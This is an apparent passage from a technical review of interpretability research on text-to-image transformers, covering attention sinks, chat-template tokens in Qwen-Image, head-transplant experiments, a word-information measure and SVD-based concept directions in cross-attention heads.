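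Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, removed three frequent sinks from FLUX.1-dev throughout generation: two text positions and the image patch in the bottom-left corner. They used GenEval's own scoring, and the score fell from 67.1 to 64.8. The score on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long and detailed prompts, rose from 83.7 to 84.2, and ImageReward also rose slightly. The GenEval drop is small and the paper doesn't break it down by prompt type, but it shows that a test of composition can get worse while broader scores improve.

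The heads that contain sinks seem to matter more than the sinks, evidently because these heads also have other functions. In the 50 heads of FLUX.1-dev with the most concentrated attention, discouraging attention to the sinks lowered four quality scores by an average of 0.2%, and setting the sinks' values to zero lowered them by 0.7%. Removing the heads lowered them by 4.2%. In Z-Image, another diffusion transformer, removing the 50 most concentrated heads reduced the GenEval score from 76.2 to 72.9, while removing random heads reduced it to 74.0.

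At least one image generator does need its sink. Li, Yang and colleagues also tested Infinity-2B, which builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of by diffusion. Removing its first token from the start cut the GenEval score from 64.6 to 11.4. That token is the only one at the coarsest scale, so all the finer scales build on it.

### The template tokens in Qwen-Image

Li and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion from Wu and Summa. Qwen-Image's text encoder is a language model made for conversation, so the software wraps every prompt in a chat template. The denoiser receives the prompt's tokens followed by five template tokens: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

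In Qwen-Image, these five template tokens received 76% of the attention that image tokens gave to text on GenEval prompts, which average about eight tokens. On DPG-Bench prompts, which average 82 tokens, their share was only 29%, although each template token still received about seven times as much attention as the average prompt token. FLUX.2's longer template, which has 33 tokens, received 92% of this attention on GenEval prompts.

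The template tokens follow the prompt, so the text encoder could have stored a summary of the prompt in them. To test this, Li and colleagues averaged the template tokens' vectors over 100 prompts and replaced the original vectors with these averages for 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the new and original pictures was 0.99. A few pictures changed drastically, but stronger classifier-free guidance mostly restored the intended object. The template tokens therefore contain little information about the particular prompt when they enter the denoiser.

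To find out whether they acquire such information later, the researchers ran a version of Qwen-Image trained to work in two steps, and used only one step. For the prompt "An apple", they blocked attention in the first block of the denoiser, then in the first two, and so on:

- When the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, the apple remained.
- When the template tokens couldn't attend to the image tokens, the apple disappeared once the blocking covered the first two blocks. Blocking only the first had little effect.

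Li and colleagues infer that the meaning of "apple" travels indirectly. It passes from the prompt to the image tokens in the first block, from the image tokens to the template tokens in the second, and from the template tokens back to the image tokens in later blocks. The researchers call the template tokens "implicit semantic registers". *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) reports something similar in image editing, where padding tokens take in information from a reference picture.

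The result of the blocking experiment has another possible explanation. A template token that can't attend to the picture must give all its attention to text, which may make its activations abnormal. Image tokens give about a fifth of their attention to the template tokens, so abnormal activations there could ruin the apple even if the template tokens didn't store information about it.

Copying activations from another prompt avoids this problem, because every copied vector comes from a normal run. Li and colleagues copied the template tokens' queries, keys and values from a run with the prompt "A banana" into the apple run. The picture changed drastically after only a fraction of the blocks, but it never became a banana and instead drifted towards a portrait of a person, which is what the model produces when the prompt is empty.

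Copying the prompt tokens' queries, keys and values instead left the apple almost unchanged until the copying covered nearly all the blocks, and even then it didn't produce a banana. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal that the image takes its meaning from the prompt tokens in the first block, because supplying the keys and values for "banana" there should then have started to produce a banana. Li and colleagues conclude from these tests that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, also carry part of the object's identity. The template tokens evidently help preserve the object, but the evidence that they store it is much weaker.

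### Turning an apple into a banana

The experiment that did produce a banana moved whole attention heads between runs. The model has 1,440 heads, and the procedure was:

1. Generate "An apple" and "A banana" separately.
2. Rank the heads by how much attention their image tokens give to the words of the prompt.
3. Copy the queries, keys and values of some heads from the banana run into the apple run.
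4. Repeat with more and more heads.

When Li and colleagues started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, the apple became a banana after they had worked through about 18% of the heads (roughly 260). When they started with the heads that attended most, the banana didn't appear, and the picture drifted towards the default portrait. Other pairs of objects showed the same pattern, and the FLUX.2 results were consistent with it.

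Of the first 270 heads in the successful order, 89 were in the first ten of the model's 60 blocks and 85 were in the last ten. Copying only the early group was enough to change the fruit. Copying only the late group also changed it, but with some distortion, and copying only the 96 heads in between had almost no effect. This suggests that the early blocks determine which object to draw, even within a single denoising step.

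The experiment provides less evidence about the template tokens. A head that attends little to the prompt may attend almost entirely to the image tokens rather than the template. The copied queries, keys and values also included those of the image tokens, which already contained information about the partly formed banana, so the transplant could have carried some of that information over directly. A more specific test would rank the heads by their attention to the template tokens and copy only those tokens' keys and values.

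### Whether the prompt-reading heads are inert

The heads that attend most to the prompt seem more likely to help specify the object than to be "causally inert", as Li and colleagues describe them. When the team copied these heads' activations from the banana run into the apple run, the image changed from an apple to a portrait. If the heads had no effect, the apple would have remained. Their activations for "banana" probably conflicted with the rest of the apple run but were not enough to produce a banana.

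The main evidence that these heads are inert is that the model still works without many of them. The researchers removed the heads with the most attention to the prompt during the last 80% of the denoising steps and measured the results on GenEval. HPSv3 is another automatic estimate of people's preferences.

| Heads removed | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| 216 | 75.8 | 9.47 |
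| 288 | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| 360 | 74.7 | 8.76 |
| 400 | 74.0 | 8.44 |

Removing 360 heads, a quarter of the total, cuts computation in the attention layers by 20% and lowers the GenEval score by only 1.4 points. But Li and colleagues kept every head for the first fifth of the steps because those steps are more sensitive and determine the object's identity. The prompt had already shaped the picture by the time they removed the heads, so the result shows only that the model can finish a picture without them.

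Removing 288 heads at a time also complicates the case for the template tokens. The score was 75.5 after removing the heads with the most attention to the prompt, 69.6 after removing those with the most attention to the template, and 51.3 after removing random heads. The template heads therefore matter more than the prompt heads in the later steps, but both groups matter much less than heads chosen at random. The random selection probably included many heads that attend almost entirely to other parts of the picture. Removing even a small fraction of those heads broke the picture into incoherent patches.

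None of this tests relations. Position prompts are one of GenEval's six groups, and the overall score is normally the average of the six. Position accuracy could have fallen by 8.4 points with the other groups unchanged, and the total would have dropped by only 1.4. The paper doesn't report group scores. The transplants used simple objects, and a head that responds to "above" might well contribute nothing to drawing an apple. Wang and colleagues found a head of this kind in a small transformer, where removing the information it took from the relation words halved the accuracy of the arrangement.

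Transplants could test relations in Qwen-Image too. Researchers could run "a square above a circle" and "a square below a circle" from the same seed, then copy the activations of the prompt-reading heads from one run into the other during the early steps. If the objects changed places, that would show that those heads affect the objects' positions.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Wu and Summa find that their model does not need its sinks, while Li and colleagues find that disrupting the sinks in their model destroys the object. Both results could be right, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

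Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template, so its sinks may function differently from Qwen-Image's template tokens. The interventions also differed. Wu and Summa stopped other tokens from attending to a few sinks in at most three of the 24 layers but left the sinks' contents intact, so the image tokens could get the same information from those sinks in other layers, or from other tokens. Li and colleagues changed the contents of all five template tokens over several consecutive blocks. A model could still work after losing one such token in a few places, yet depend on the whole group.

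The studies also define success differently. Li and colleagues checked whether an apple was still an apple after one denoising step. Wu and Summa averaged CLIP-T over hundreds of pictures made in 20 steps, which gave the model more chances to recover. Both interventions visibly changed the pictures, and the disagreement is mainly about whether the change mattered.

A shared experiment would stop Qwen-Image's image tokens from attending to the five template tokens, in every layer and at every step, and score the pictures with GenEval's detector. As a control, researchers would instead block five other text tokens that receive less attention. Repeating both tests in Stable Diffusion 3, with its five strongest sinks in place of the template tokens, would separate the effect of the model from that of the method.

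In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers from scratch on captions divided into sections with headings. The template tokens (heading markers and line breaks) received more than 20 times as much attention as an average token. Yet deleting the headings from the prompts while keeping the descriptions lowered the DPG-Bench score only from 78.6 to 77.2. Other tokens may have replaced the markers as attention sinks, but the markers themselves evidently contributed little.

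Suppressing sinks didn't reliably improve the images, either. Zhang and colleagues added gates, learned multipliers that can reduce the output of attention. On short prompts without headings, a standard gate raised the score from 55.5 to 59.0. Their own gate, which also depends on the denoising step, reached 60.7 even though it suppressed the first layer's sinks less. With this gate, image tokens attended more to text in the early steps and less in the late ones. Reversing the gates' learned schedule lowered the score by 2.6 points, so the timing matters.

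### Measuring what a word changes

Kong and colleagues propose an alternative to attention maps that compares the denoiser's predictions with and without a word. They add noise to a picture, ask the model to predict that noise from the full caption, and ask again with the word left out. If the two predictions agree, the word adds nothing. At position j in the picture, the measure is

i_j = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(x_α | c) − ε̂(x_α | y, c))_j²] dα

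Here y is the word, c is the rest of the caption, x_α is the picture with noise added, and ε̂ is the predicted noise. E averages over noise samples, and the integral sums over all noise levels α. Adding up i_j over all positions gives the word's total for that picture. For a perfect denoiser, the average of this total over pictures and captions equals the conditional mutual information, a standard measure of how much the word reveals about the picture when the rest of the caption is already known.

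For example, suppose the model predicts a noise value of 0.30 at some position with the word "bed" and 0.28 without it. The squared difference is 0.0004. If the prediction without the word were 0.10 instead, the squared difference would be 0.04, a hundred times as large.

This measure depends considerably on context. In one image, the word "airplane" contributed almost nothing because the caption also contained "turboprop". In another, a woman lay in a hospital bed, and attention to "bed" highlighted the bed. But when the researchers regenerated the image without that word, the bed still appeared, because the rest of the caption was enough for the model to generate it.

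To test the measure more widely, Kong and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 backwards from real photographs to find noise that would reproduce them, then regenerated them with one word removed from the prompt. The information measure predicted the total change in a picture much better than attention did, but it was less good at predicting where the change would occur. The correlations with the change at each pixel were 0.73 for the information measure and 0.77 for attention in one picture, and 0.25 and −0.21 in another. Both did badly when removing a word altered the whole scene.

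The comparison favours the information measure because that measure already involves removing the word and recording how the model's predictions change, whereas an attention map comes from a single run with the word present. But this difference is also a good reason to prefer the information measure for studying what a word does.

Attention was still slightly better at outlining objects, with a mean IoU of 35.4 compared with 33.6 for the information measure. Combining the two raised the score to 42.8. The information measure predicted a word's total effect better despite its lower IoU, which is further evidence that a good outline doesn't measure a word's influence.

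The information measure is useful for relations because it removes the word before the text encoder runs. Unlike an attention map, it therefore also captures any information about "above" that the encoder would have added to its representation of "circle". In ordinary captions, however, verbs, adjectives and prepositions usually scored close to zero given the other words. A model hardly needs "on" to arrange a woman and a hospital bed correctly. Captions such as "a square above a circle" would be a better test, because the shapes give no clue to their arrangement.

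Kong and colleagues also used a version of the measure to choose between correct captions and captions with the objects swapped. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 69.1%, compared with 51.4% for OpenCLIP, which has the same text encoder. Most of the improvement came from captions that relate very different things, such as "a boy sitting on a chair". The swapped caption, "a chair sitting on a boy", is implausible whatever the photograph shows, so the score may partly reflect which captions make sense. *Diffusion PID* extends the approach by separating what each word contributes alone, what several words repeat, and what they contribute only in combination. A relation should fall mostly into the last category, since "above" determines a layout only together with the two objects.

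Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, remove one word from the prompt, keep the seed, and score how much the words' relative contributions to each attention head change. This identifies the heads that respond to the deletion, but finding out which of them alter the picture would require changing the heads themselves.

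### What the heads write into the picture

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set the attention weights aside and study what cross-attention heads write into the picture. They combine each head's value and output matrices into one matrix and split it into simpler parts with singular value decomposition:

W_V W_O = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

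Each part responds to one direction, u_i, in the text token and adds another, v_i, to the image token, scaled by σ_i.

To find the parts that matter for a concept, the researchers compare two prompts that differ only in that concept, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a nude woman". If d is the difference between the average text vectors of the two prompts, the score for each part is

σ_i |d · u_i|

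Suppose one part has a strength of 4 and a d · u of 0.5, while another has a strength of 0.1 and a d · u of 2. Multiplying gives scores of 2 and 0.2, so the first part matters ten times as much, even though the text changed less along its direction.

Bae and colleagues found that a small number of these directions represented each concept. Setting the highest-scoring parts to zero during generation required no retraining and removed the concept about as well as existing methods. This is causal evidence that the model uses these directions to draw the concept.

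*Not All Steps Matter* (Bandara, Kumari and Cheung, 2026) measured when and where such directions are active in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The study tested 36 concepts, split equally among objects, artistic styles and sensitive content such as nudity and violence. For each concept, it recorded the outputs of the cross-attention heads with and without the concept in the prompt. The five most active of the 128 heads supplied 22% of the total for objects, 23% for sensitive content and 18% for styles, compared with the 3.9% expected if all heads contributed equally.

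The concepts' activity faded during generation, fastest for sensitive content and slowest for styles. The slow decline for styles fits Tinaz and colleagues' finding that style edits worked best in the middle stage. Because the activity fades, removing the same directions at the same strength at every step does unnecessary damage, so Bandara and colleagues weakened the removal as the concept's activity declined.

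To use this method on spatial relations, researchers would first need to keep the positions in the picture separate. Bandara and colleagues average the heads' outputs over all positions, which loses little for a concept such as "church". But a head that marks the upper half of the canvas for "above" and the lower half for "below" could have the same average output in both cases, and the measurement would then miss the relation. Measuring each position separately would show whether a few heads and directions also carry "above" in a large model. Researchers could then remove those directions and check whether the objects lose their arrangement but keep their shapes and colours.
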